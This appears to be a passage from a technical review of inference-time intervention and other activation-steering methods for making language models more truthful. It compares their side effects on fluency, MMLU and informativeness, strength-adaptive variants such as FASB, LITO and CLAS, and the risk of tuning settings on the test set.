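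Tests on other question sets could better separate truthfulness from a cautious style, which should help less where the questions aren't traps, but the results conflict. Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA offsets to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model had to rate the true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues also found gains on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where MC2 rose from 49.5 to 56.5 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 66.5 on TriviaQA. Yin and colleagues found losses on the same chat model, from 62.9% to 60.6% on Natural Questions and from 76.5% to 72.7% on TriviaQA.

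The two later papers used different scores and may have used different strengths, which could explain the disagreement. Even the gains are ambiguous. GPT-4 wrote the false answers and people wrote the true ones, so an edit that favours one style of wording could raise the score without improving the model's grasp of the facts. A test that has the model write answers to ordinary factual questions, and counts correct, wrong and evasive replies separately, would address the objection more directly.

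## How much fluency and general ability does the edit cost?

At its published settings, ITI makes models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, some much more than others. Results on general ability conflict, as ITI raised one model's MMLU score by more than four points but lowered a related model's score by three. Broader audits of steering, which added vectors to whole layers instead of heads, found that side effects usually grow with the strength of the edit.

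### The cost on ordinary text

Li and colleagues measured cross-entropy and KL divergence on part of Open Web Text, a collection of web pages. Because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, a rise in cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by a factor that depends only on the size of the rise:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{edited}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}}} = e^{\Delta \mathrm{CE}}$$

| Model | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Factor | KL divergence |
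|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.16 → 2.48 | 8.7 → 11.9 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 2.56 → 2.92 | 12.9 → 18.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 2.63 → 3.36 | 13.9 → 28.8 | 2.1 | 1.41 |

On average (geometric mean), the edited LLaMA-7B gave the token that actually came next about 27% less probability than before, and the edited Vicuna gave it about half as much as before. *Inference-Time Intervention* describes the loss of fluency as relatively low, which seems fair for Alpaca but not for Vicuna, which lost much more fluency for about the same gain in True.

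If the KL figures average over the original model's predictions, as in the formula given earlier, then e raised to the KL divergence is the factor by which the edit lowers the probability of a typical token that the original model would have written. This factor is about 1.5 for LLaMA-7B, 1.8 for Alpaca and 4.1 for Vicuna. In all three models it is larger than the rise in perplexity, so the edit lowered the probability of tokens the original model favoured more than it lowered the probability of tokens that people wrote. Some of the change in predictions therefore did no harm on web text.

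Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on truthful answers did no harm by these measures. Cross-entropy fell from 2.16 to 2.10, and KL divergence was only 0.01. But Li and colleagues alternated this training with further training on Open Web Text, which also supplied the test text, because both measures rose drastically without it. The fine-tuned model also scored lower than ITI on True×Info, 36.1 against 43.5.

Fluency also seems to depend on the quality of the directions. The cross-entropy of 2.48 in the table comes from a run that used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, apparently at the default α = 15. In another run on LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used half of the questions and a higher strength, α = 20, and cross-entropy rose only to 2.41, with a KL divergence of 0.27. The stronger edit did less damage, probably because more data gave less noisy directions. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*,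 Bas and Novak (2025) steered a whole layer towards a vegan persona and similarly found that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher strengths before answer quality collapsed.

### What these measures miss in long answers

Cross-entropy and KL divergence score each prediction separately, with human-written text as the context. When the model writes an answer, the context for each new word includes the model's own earlier words, including any odd ones, and ITI adds its offset again at every step.

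Suppose the text has a 0.2% chance at each token of breaking down and never recovering. About 96% of 20-token answers would be intact, but only about 37% of 500-token answers. The figures on web text would hardly change, because there the model predicts each token from clean text.

Most of the evidence on head edits comes from short responses. TruthfulQA answers are usually a sentence or two, and MMLU requires only a choice among four options. Yin and colleagues list their focus on short contexts and responses as a limitation of their LoFiT tests. Responses can also break down abruptly as the edit gets stronger. In whole-layer tests by Bodin and colleagues, nearly all replies were coherent at one strength and none were at twice that strength.

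Perplexity can also understate the damage when researchers compute it on the edited model's own output. A sentence that repeats over and over is easy to predict, so a broken answer can get a good score. Ong, Sim and colleagues therefore measured both the perplexity of each reply and how much of it was unique (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026).

The web-text figures are also averages that mostly reflect easy tokens, such as articles and prepositions. A model may predict these as well as it did before the edit and still choose the wrong noun.

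### Opposite results on MMLU

Li and colleagues took the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to MMLU. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.71% to 40.16%. Since random guessing scores 25%, this is a large gain relative to what the model could do before. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knows is

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

where *s* is its score. By this formula the share rose from about 14% to 20%.

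Yin and colleagues got the opposite result on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They edited the model using TruthfulQA with ITI and three training methods (RED, LoRA and LoFiT), then tested each edited model on other question sets without further training. RED trains scaling factors and offsets for the model's hidden vectors and doesn't select heads. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small correction to the model's weights. LoFiT edited 10% of the heads. Scores are percentages.

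| Method | TruthfulQA MC1 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| ITI | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| RED | 54.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

ITI improved TruthfulQA scores the least and lowered scores on all three other tests. LoFiT improved TruthfulQA the most without lowering any of the other scores. Training alone doesn't guarantee that other scores hold up, since RED, which is also trained, lowered MMLU by 4.9 points, more than ITI did.

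The differences between the MMLU scores are too large to be due to chance. The test set has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 0.4 points if the researchers used all of them.

### Which explanation fits the conflict

Li and colleagues attribute their gain on MMLU to the benchmark's similarity to TruthfulQA in format and type of question. If they are right, the edit may have helped LLaMA-7B use a question-and-answer format more than it helped it recall facts. LLaMA-7B is a base model, trained only to continue text, so it has room to improve at answering questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat had already learned to answer questions during its later training, so an edit could add little, and only the damage would show in its score.

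The fluency figures partly support this. ITI hurt fluency on web text more in Vicuna, which was also trained for conversation, than in LLaMA-7B. But it raised perplexity only slightly more in Alpaca, which was trained to follow instructions, than in LLaMA-7B, so the type of model isn't a complete explanation. MMLU scores for the two fine-tuned models would have been the most direct check, but Li and colleagues published none.

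The prompts may also have differed. Yin and colleagues used zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples. Li and colleagues also call their test "true zero-shot", but they mean that they tuned nothing for the new datasets, so it is unclear how many example questions came before each MMLU item. Examples show a model the expected format, so an edit that helps with format can help more when the prompt has none.

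Differences in scoring are a less likely explanation. Both teams ran MMLU with the same open-source package, though they cite versions from 2021 and 2023, which may score questions differently. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Yin and colleagues used the same questions as Li and colleagues and the same method of ranking a true answer against a false one.

The unedited models still scored very differently on those shared questions. LLaMA-7B was 13 points ahead on TriviaQA, and Llama-2-7B-Chat was 16 points ahead on Natural Questions. These gaps are several times larger than any effect of ITI. Either the two models respond very differently to the false answers, or the two set-ups differ in some other way. Either way, it would be unwise to read much into a change of two or three points between papers.

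Tuning could also explain the losses. Zhan and colleagues tested a range of strengths on the same chat model and found that 10 worked best. If Yin and colleagues kept the α = 15 from their main comparison for this model, their edit was probably stronger than the best setting.

The evidence doesn't single out one cause. The format benefit and the general damage could both be real, in proportions that depend on the model and the strength of the edit. Both papers report MMLU at only one setting of ITI, so neither shows whether a weaker edit would have preserved the chat model's knowledge. Running the same edit on both models with the same prompt, at several strengths, would separate the explanations.

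Yin and colleagues suggest that LoFiT generalizes well because it changes so few parameters, about 12,000 against 262,000 for RED and 4.2 million for LoRA. Their MMLU results fit this explanation poorly. The model kept its MMLU score under LoRA, which changed the most parameters, and lost the most under RED, which changed about a sixteenth as many.

The size of the offsets is a more likely reason. On TruthfulQA, LoFiT trains with direct preference optimization, a loss that rewards the model for preferring a truthful answer to a false one more strongly than the original model does. The loss flattens once that preference is strong, so further training does little to enlarge the offsets. ITI adds its offset of fifteen standard deviations regardless of how truthful the model already is.

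A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit is harmless. In one of Tallini and colleagues' head edits, perplexity rose by more than half while the MMLU score stayed the same.

### Audits of whole-layer steering

Three recent audits measured side effects far more broadly, but all three studied vectors added to the residual stream at whole layers, so their numbers don't carry over directly to head edits.

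*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of making Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a given concept in their answers. Most of the methods add or adjust vectors inside the model, and prompting and fine-tuning serve as baselines. The paper tracks eleven side effects, covering fluency, relevance to the instruction, precise instruction-following, knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias and two aspects of safety behaviour.

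Yang and colleagues divided each of the eleven changes by the full range of its measure and averaged the results with equal weight. A composite cost of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of 10% of the range.

Increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the loss of fluency and general ability. The best-performing vector method, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It raised the 0-to-2 concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite costs of 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

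No vector method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having a higher composite cost. This result doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and for both models, in more than 99.8% of the draws, no competing method beat the prompt on both effect and cost. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% and 92%.

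The table shows the gap between the methods on a separate test of 50 concepts. It gives changes on 0-to-2 scales for English prompts, with the 2-billion-parameter model first and the 9-billion-parameter model second.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
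| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| Random control | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.03 |

The difference-of-averages method is the most similar to ITI, since it adds the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. On the smaller model, it lost nearly as much fluency as it gained in concept score. Methods that compute a direction without training it generally did worse, perhaps because the calculation doesn't account for how the model behaves after the edit. LoFiT's advantage over ITI fits this pattern.

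Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because a model can easily mention a concept when told to, whereas ITI's target, truthfulness, is harder to prompt for. Another language model scored fluency from at most 128 tokens of text, so the scores have the same weakness as other short tests. That model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.58 against 0.57), but both correlations are only moderate.

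The same edit can reduce fluency more on unfamiliar input. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller model prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference-of-averages method raised the concept score by the same amount, 0.31, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. Published measurements of ITI's side effects come almost entirely from English text.

On the smaller model, some low-strength edits raised MMLU above the unsteered score, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A small random disturbance would have a similar effect in both directions, so these gains come from the direction itself. ITI's gain on LLaMA-7B could have the same cause, and applying its offsets in reverse would be an easy way to check.

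### Side effects that fluency checks don't catch

Ong and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour at strengths where the replies were still fluent. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness or empathy, and another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. For each pair of steered and scored behaviours, they fitted a line to the score against steering strength, and counted a side effect if the slope was statistically reliable across 96 prompts.

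Each test paired a steered behaviour with another behaviour, and between 33% and 50% of these pairs showed a reliable side effect. That is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. A model can therefore pass a fluency check and still have dozens of unintended changes in behaviour.

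About 64% of this variation lies along a single axis from elaborate to terse answers, so an edit that makes a model more thorough also tends to make it offer more examples and take more initiative. ITI sometimes appears to make a model more cautious, which could plausibly move it along such an axis, though Ong and colleagues didn't test ITI.

Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. In ITI's random-direction control, the random offsets may have been shorter than the real ones. Ong and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every vector to length one before multiplying by the strength, so their random vectors were longer than the real ones. Side effects on behaviour therefore seem to depend mainly on what a direction represents and much less on the size of the change. However, Ong and colleagues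 used only one random seed and six test conditions for this control.

Side effects are also hard to predict from the cosine similarity between steering directions, which explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The similarity is the same whichever direction is steered, but among pairs with reliable effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

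Ong and colleagues also note that steering for harmless purposes can unintentionally weaken safety behaviours such as refusal.

All these scores depend on a language model as judge. A second judge model from another developer agreed closely with the first. When one of the researchers acted as a rater, however, their agreement with the judge's ranking met the researchers' own standard on only four of fifteen behaviours.

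Bas and Novak found the steepest losses. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas, writing styles and imitations of public figures, at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the target behaviour rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. A strength that works well for the target behaviour can therefore still reduce coherence and relevance.

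On a scale from 0 to 100, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were prompted instead. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. These averages cover all the trials, which probably include strengths well past the best one, so they overstate the loss from a well-tuned edit. Some loss of relevance is also intended, since a model steered to be a vegan advocate will drift towards food whatever the question. The loss of coherence is not intended, and the steered answers were more often repetitive or off the point.

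### What is missing for edits to heads

Li and colleagues argue that editing selected heads disturbs a model less than editing the whole stream, because it leaves irrelevant heads alone. The audits can't confirm this, since Yang and colleagues catalogue ITI but did not include it in the 23 methods they tested, and the other two audits covered only whole-layer vectors. The head offsets in each layer add up to one constant vector, so head editing is likely to have the same kinds of side effects, though they could be smaller or larger.

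No one has published figures for ITI's truth offsets on how often long answers break down, how well the edited model follows detailed instructions, or how its behaviour changes in languages other than English. There is also no curve of MMLU against strength or head count. Tallini and colleagues measured MMLU for head edits, but they chose strengths that kept the score almost unchanged, so their results can't show where it starts to fall.

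It is also unclear how the losses in fluency and general ability change with model size. Yin and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the three audits had 12 billion. Yang and colleagues' audit code is public, so adding ITI to it and testing a grid of head counts and strengths would be a practical way to fill most of these gaps.

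## Does adjusting the strength to each answer reduce the side effects?

Adjusting the strength to each answer often improves the target behaviour more than using one fixed strength, but there is little evidence that it reduces side effects. In principle it should, because answers that are already good can be left unedited. However, FASB, the most closely studied version for attention heads, probably edits nearly every answer at much the same strength, so its results are a weak test of that idea.

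### Why a variable strength should help

ITI adds the same offset to every answer, including those that were already right. The offset can't make those answers truer, but it can make them vaguer or wrong. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 67% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, so an edit that acted only on the other third should bring the same gain with less damage.

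The saving depends on how well a detector can tell which answers need the edit. Suppose a share q of answers need it, and the detector catches a share h of those but also flags a share f of the good ones. Assume, as the theory of small edits suggests, that the gain grows in proportion to the strength and the damage with its square. The detector misses some answers, so the strength must rise by a factor of 1/h to keep the same total gain. The damage, compared with editing every answer at a fixed strength, is then

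$$\frac{hq + f(1-q)}{h^2}$$

With q at one third and a detector equally accurate on good and bad answers, this gives:

| Detector accuracy | Damage relative to a fixed edit with the same gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.63 |
| 67% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.30 |

Using a detector that is right two thirds of the time causes as many side effects as editing every answer, and using a less accurate one causes more. Real edits are too strong for these figures to be exact, but they show how quickly the advantage shrinks as the detector gets worse.

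### How FASB sets the strength

FASB uses the same probes for three jobs: choosing the heads, providing the directions, and watching the answer as the model writes it. For TruthfulQA, Cheng and colleagues kept the 24 heads whose probes were most accurate. After each new token *j*, FASB averages those probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{(l,h) \in S} \left(1 - \mathrm{probe}_l^h(z_{l,j}^h)\right)$$

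The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. If p stays below a threshold β, the model continues without an edit.
2. If p exceeds β, FASB deletes the last ten tokens.
3. It sets the strength to r = α·p, so an answer that looks worse gets a larger offset.
4. The model writes the deleted tokens again, and everything after them, with r times the probe's weights added to each chosen head.

FASB starts checking at the tenth token and stops checking after the first correction. The strength r depends on the answer, but it stays constant from the correction to the end, even if the answer recovers. With the best settings, β = 0.4 and α = 60, r is either zero or between 24 and 60.

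Cheng and colleagues check the answer because the question alone provides little information. When they applied the probes to TruthfulQA's questions, the estimates were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Setting the strength from the question alone gave a True×Info score of 72.55, compared with 80.56 for the full method.

### What FASB gained

All four rows come from tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with scores in percent.

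| Method | True | Info | True×Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.83 | 99.51 | 66.50 | 33.41 |
| ITI | 94.49 | 80.55 | 76.11 | 38.31 |
| FASB, probe weights as directions | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 | 48.71 |
| FASB, difference of averages as directions | 88.37 | 94.98 | 83.94 | 46.14 |

Assuming every uninformative answer is true, the main version of FASB gave useful answers to about 80% of the questions, compared with 75% for ITI. The two gave almost the same number of false answers, so FASB's gain came from replacing evasive answers with useful ones. The version built on averages gave useful answers to 83% of the questions and evasive answers to only 5%, but nearly 12% of its answers were false. Which version is better depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with an evasive one.

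### Whether to edit, and how strongly

Unlike ITI, FASB uses a threshold to determine whether to edit an answer, and it adjusts the strength of each edit. Cheng and colleagues also tested the threshold with a fixed strength. Their threshold sweep includes β = 0, which edits every answer but still adjusts the strength. With ITI and the full method, these tests cover all four combinations of the two features.

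| Threshold | Adjusted strength | True×Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No (ITI) | 76.11 | 38.31 |
| Yes | No | 82.08 | 42.96 |
| No | Yes | 78.16 | 46.63 |
| Yes | Yes (FASB) | 80.56 | 48.71 |

On written answers, most of the improvement appears to come from the threshold. It added 6.0 points to True×Info when the strength was fixed and 2.4 when it was adjusted. Adjusting the strength added 2.1 points without the threshold and lost 1.5 with it, and differences that small could be noise. On multiple choice, adjusting the strength helped more, adding between 5.8 and 8.3 points to MC1, while the threshold added between 2.1 and 4.7.

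If the threshold spared almost no good answers, though, it can't have helped by sparing them. Cheng and colleagues counted where in the answer their detector triggered.

| Threshold β | Tokens 0–10 | Tokens 10–20 | Tokens 20–50 | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 304 | 94 | 9 | 407 |
| 0.5 | 166 | 159 | 75 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 109 | 222 | 352 |

The FASB evaluation used cross-validation over two runs, so each run probably tested about 409 of the 817 questions. If the counts come from one run, the best threshold flagged nearly every answer, including the two thirds that were already true. If they come from all 817 questions, it flagged about half. The counts of 407 and 400 are close enough to suggest a ceiling near 409, which points to the one-run reading. That reading would conflict with the paper's explanation that FASB does better because it leaves correct answers alone.

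The strength hardly varied either. Of the 304 answers flagged at the first check with β = 0.4, only 21 would also have been flagged with β = 0.6. At α = 60, the other 283 received a strength between 24 and 36.

The gap between ITI and FASB more likely comes from other differences in the set-up. The paper's row for using the same strength on every answer has exactly ITI's scores, so it appears to be ITI itself. If so, the effect of any difference in heads, directions or average strength would count as a benefit of the threshold.

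The multiple-choice gains have another possible explanation. If FASB computes its estimate separately for each prewritten answer, false answers receive larger offsets than true ones, and the score partly reflects how the probes classify each answer. Gains on other benchmarks fit this explanation. FASB raised accuracy from 60.2% to 93.5% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, and from 64.4% to 90.0% on COPA, a test of cause and effect. No other steering method in the comparison gained more than 3.3 points on either.

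### Why FASB goes back ten tokens

Without the step that deletes and rewrites tokens, True×Info fell to 62.11, below the unedited model's 66.50. By the time a detector flags a wrong answer, the model has usually already written the false claim. An offset applied after "You will have seven years of bad luck" can only affect the text that follows.

Restarting every flagged answer from the beginning helped a little more, giving a True×Info of 81.60. Judging each answer only once it was complete gave 81.96 and the highest MC1, 50.67. A complete answer is easier to judge, but this version writes every flagged answer twice.

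Timing also explains why True×Info dropped to 63.29 at β = 0.6. Most alarms at that threshold came after the twentieth token, when deleting ten tokens no longer reaches the start of the answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be too much intervention, but a higher threshold leads to less intervention.

### Does FASB make answers less informative?

FASB's Info score is 85.81, almost 14 points below the unedited model's. The sweeps suggest that the offset didn't cause this drop, even though it seems to be a large part of the drop under ITI. Info was already 84.35 at α = 2, where the edit is about a thirtieth of its usual size. It was the same at α = 5, and at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, where the detector probably flagged no written answers.

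Most likely, 84.35 is the unedited model's score in FASB's own test set-up, and 99.51 comes from a different one, perhaps with another prompt or length limit. In that case, FASB's best setting did not reduce informativeness. If ITI was also tested in FASB's set-up, its loss on this model would be about 4 points rather than 19.

The strength sweep, here in part, gives a clearer picture of how Info responds.

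| α | True (%) | Info (%) | True×Info (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.24 | 84.35 | 56.72 |
| 25 | 80.18 | 91.06 | 73.01 |
| 45 | 83.61 | 93.88 | 78.49 |
| 60 | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 |
| 70 | 93.26 | 76.38 | 71.24 |
| 100 | 97.83 | 18.51 | 18.11 |

Info rose until α reached about 45, then collapsed, falling from 86% at α = 60 to 19% at α = 100. Adjusting the strength to each answer therefore did not protect FASB from the effects of setting α too high. A user who chose α = 45 would lose two points of True×Info but stay much further from the values at which Info collapses.

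### Adjusting the strength to the head

REAL's "adaptive" strength varies by head, not by answer, so it can't weaken the edit when an answer is already right. For each head, Zhan and colleagues train one small model on the head's codes from true answers and another on its codes from false answers. They then score each answer by how much more likely its code is under the first model than under the second, and use these scores to get the relevance score that sets the head's weight. The weighting helped most at high strengths and large head counts, but at a strength of 1 it lowered MC1 by more than three points.

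On written answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, REAL raised True from 33.3% to 77.6% and Info from 5.3% to 27.6%, while ITI reached 54.6% and 6.2%. REAL also edits different heads from ITI, so the weighting may explain little of the improvement. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, rated only 5% of the unedited model's answers informative, while Cheng and colleagues' judge rated nearly all of them informative, so the two papers' Info scores can't be compared.

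### Choosing among several strengths

*Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LITO, which chooses among answers generated at several strengths instead of using ITI's single tuned strength. The model answers each question five times, with α at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A small recurrent network takes the model's internal states for the five answers in order of strength and estimates whether each answer is correct. Of the answers judged correct, LITO returns the one the model was most confident in. If there are none, it returns "I have no comment".

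Results on individual questions motivated adjusting the strength to each answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed different strengths to answer different questions correctly, and no strength worked for some questions, such as one that asked it to name a red flag with a gold star.

Their main score is the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, where an abstention counts as truthful. The table gives it for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

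| Dataset | No edit | Best single strength | Most confident of five | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 38.8 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 65.4 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

The "best single strength" is a demanding baseline because the researchers chose it using the test results. LITO still beat it in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though not on TruthfulQA with this model.

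Much of LITO's gain probably comes from abstaining. Picking the most confident answer across strengths, without ever abstaining, did no better than one well-chosen strength except on TriviaQA. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that LITO trades some accuracy for truthfulness. For someone worried about evasive answers, abstaining is itself the side effect, though LITO is designed to abstain only when the model lacks the answer.

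### Learning the strength from examples

The largest gains over a fixed strength come from a method that edits whole layers. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed direction d for each layer but compute the strength anew for every token:

$$\tilde{x} = x + (c \cdot x + c_0)\, d$$

Here x is the residual stream. Training adjusts c and c₀, with the model and d frozen, to make ten example completions of the target behaviour more probable. The strength can be large for one token, zero for the next and negative for a third. In one demonstration, the method, CLAS, pushed the sentiment of two fields of the same output in opposite directions.

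Adjusting the strength to each answer, rather than fixing it, raised average accuracy across eleven tasks from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.8% to 83.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit depended heavily on the task, as these averages over four models show.

| Task | Fixed strength (%) | CLAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 |
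| Translation | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |

Changing the tone takes about the same edit strength throughout the text, so a constant strength is enough. Mathematics and translation need edits that vary over the course of the text.

Part of the gain comes from training, though. CLAS learned from worked examples, while Hsu and colleagues chose the fixed strength by trying a list of values. CLAS multiplies the stream by c and uses the result to scale d, which amounts to a small trained change to the model's computation, much like LoRA. Even with a random direction, it reached 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than a fixed strength achieved with a carefully chosen direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the random direction did worse, at 63.1%.

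CLAS improved side effects less than it improved performance on the target task. The researchers steered models towards each of three tasks and measured the change on all eleven. CLAS had about the same side effects as a fixed strength when steering towards refusing toxic requests or answering harmful ones, and about the same as LoRA when steering towards mathematics. It still offered a better trade-off because it hit the target more often.

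*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) describes DSAS, a method designed to reduce that damage. A probe in each layer estimates how much each token resembles unwanted text, and DSAS multiplies the edit by that estimate, a number between 0 and 1. The paper reports that, at the same level of general performance, edits scaled this way produce less toxic output than the same edits at a fixed strength. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, however, DSAS beat a fixed strength in only five of twelve comparisons.

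The results are compatible, because Hsu and colleagues measured only success at the target task, on prompts that all needed the edit. A gate that weakens the edit where it isn't needed can't help on those prompts. It should help on unrelated prompts, while the gains in target performance should come from learning how strong to make the edit.

### Adjusting the direction instead

The direction can also depend on the input. IDEEA picks one of several directions per head to suit the current activation. It cut the share of uninformative answers from Llama 2 7B from 37.0% to 15.2%, while ITI raised it to 45.1%. Refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% under ITI, so at least 14% of its answers must have been uninformative without being refusals, although Wang and colleagues, who report these figures, attribute ITI's result to refusals.

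In the same tests, ITI did not always make answers less informative. With strengths from 2 to 6, Info fell on three of the six models, barely changed on Qwen2.5 7B, and rose on both Gemma 2 models, from 73% to 91% on the larger one. The unedited Gemma models gave many uninformative answers, so they had room to improve.

### What a variable strength costs

LITO's network judged between 67% and 75% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers correctly, depending on the dataset. By the estimate at the start of this section, a gate that accurate would do little or nothing to reduce the side effects. FASB's probes have a harder task than their validation accuracy suggests, because they were trained on the last token of complete answers but must judge unfinished ones.

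Unfamiliar prompts are also a problem, because a probe scores any input, even one unlike its training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a second check, which measures how far a prompt lies from the examples used to build the edit. The method weakens the edit for unusual prompts and turns it off for any prompt more unusual than every one in a reference set. A truthfulness edit built from TruthfulQA would need a similar check in everyday use, where most requests are unlike that benchmark's trick questions.

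These methods differ widely in how much computation they add. FASB's checks add little because the model has already computed the head outputs, but each correction adds ten tokens, which is a third more work for a 30-token answer. LITO takes five times as long as ITI. CLAS adds one multiplication of two vectors per layer and token. Tuning it on Llama-3.1-70B took 218 seconds, compared with almost three hours for a fixed strength.

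FASB also has more settings to choose. ITI needs K and α, and FASB adds a threshold and the number of tokens to delete. The best threshold was 0.4 for True×Info but 0.5 for MC1. The threshold sweep also looks unreliable in places. Thresholds of 0 and 0.3 gave identical True and Info scores, as they would if every answer passed both thresholds at the first check. A threshold of 0.2 should then give the same scores, but its True score was ten points lower. That gap is larger than most of the differences used to choose the settings.

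## How can head count and strength be chosen without fitting the test set?

Choosing a head count and strength fairly takes three separate sets of questions, one to find the heads and directions, one to compare settings, and one to score the final choice once. Researchers have followed this practice only in part in published work on head edits. The resulting bias is probably less than a point for ITI, but it can reach several points when researchers search a large grid on a small benchmark.

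### What has to be chosen

An ITI user sets five things from data: the list of heads, the direction for each head, the spread σ along that direction, the head count K and the strength α. Methods that adjust the strength to each answer have more settings, such as FASB's threshold.

K and α carry more risk of overfitting than two numbers would suggest, because users pick the values that give a high final score. The directions for 48 heads in LLaMA-7B contain 6,144 numbers, but they come from averages of activations, computed without the final score.

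Choices such as the type of direction, the tokens that receive the offset and the wording of the prompt can also be fitted to the test set, and they are easier to overlook. Each one multiplies the number of versions of the edit that could have produced the reported result.

### How ITI's settings were chosen

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 in the sweep on 81 questions, using half for fitting and half for validation. Most of their final scores came from two-fold cross-validation, in which they fitted heads and directions on half of the 817 questions, scored the other half, and then swapped the halves, so the model never answered a question using directions built from that question.

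The 81 questions used to sweep K (the number of heads) and α (the strength) come from the same 817 that cross-validation scores, so about a tenth of the final questions had probably already influenced these settings. This is an inference from the description of the two procedures, which doesn't address the overlap. The share could be higher because the sweep averaged over five random seeds. If each seed drew new questions, about 335 of the 817 (41%) were used in the sweep at least once.

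The overlap probably did little harm. If the chosen setting scored 10 points too high on the 41 validation questions, the score over all 817 questions would rise by 10 × 41/817, or about half a point. Leaving the sweep questions out of the final score would have removed the problem but reduced the data by a tenth.

Noise is a bigger concern. If a share p of answers is good, the standard error of that share over n questions is

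$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 43% has a standard error of 7.7 points on 41 questions and 1.7 points on 817. Averaging over five seeds would reduce the 7.7 points to about 3.5 if every seed drew new questions, but not at all if the seeds reused the same ones. Neighbouring settings in a sweep over head count and strength could easily change rank by chance.

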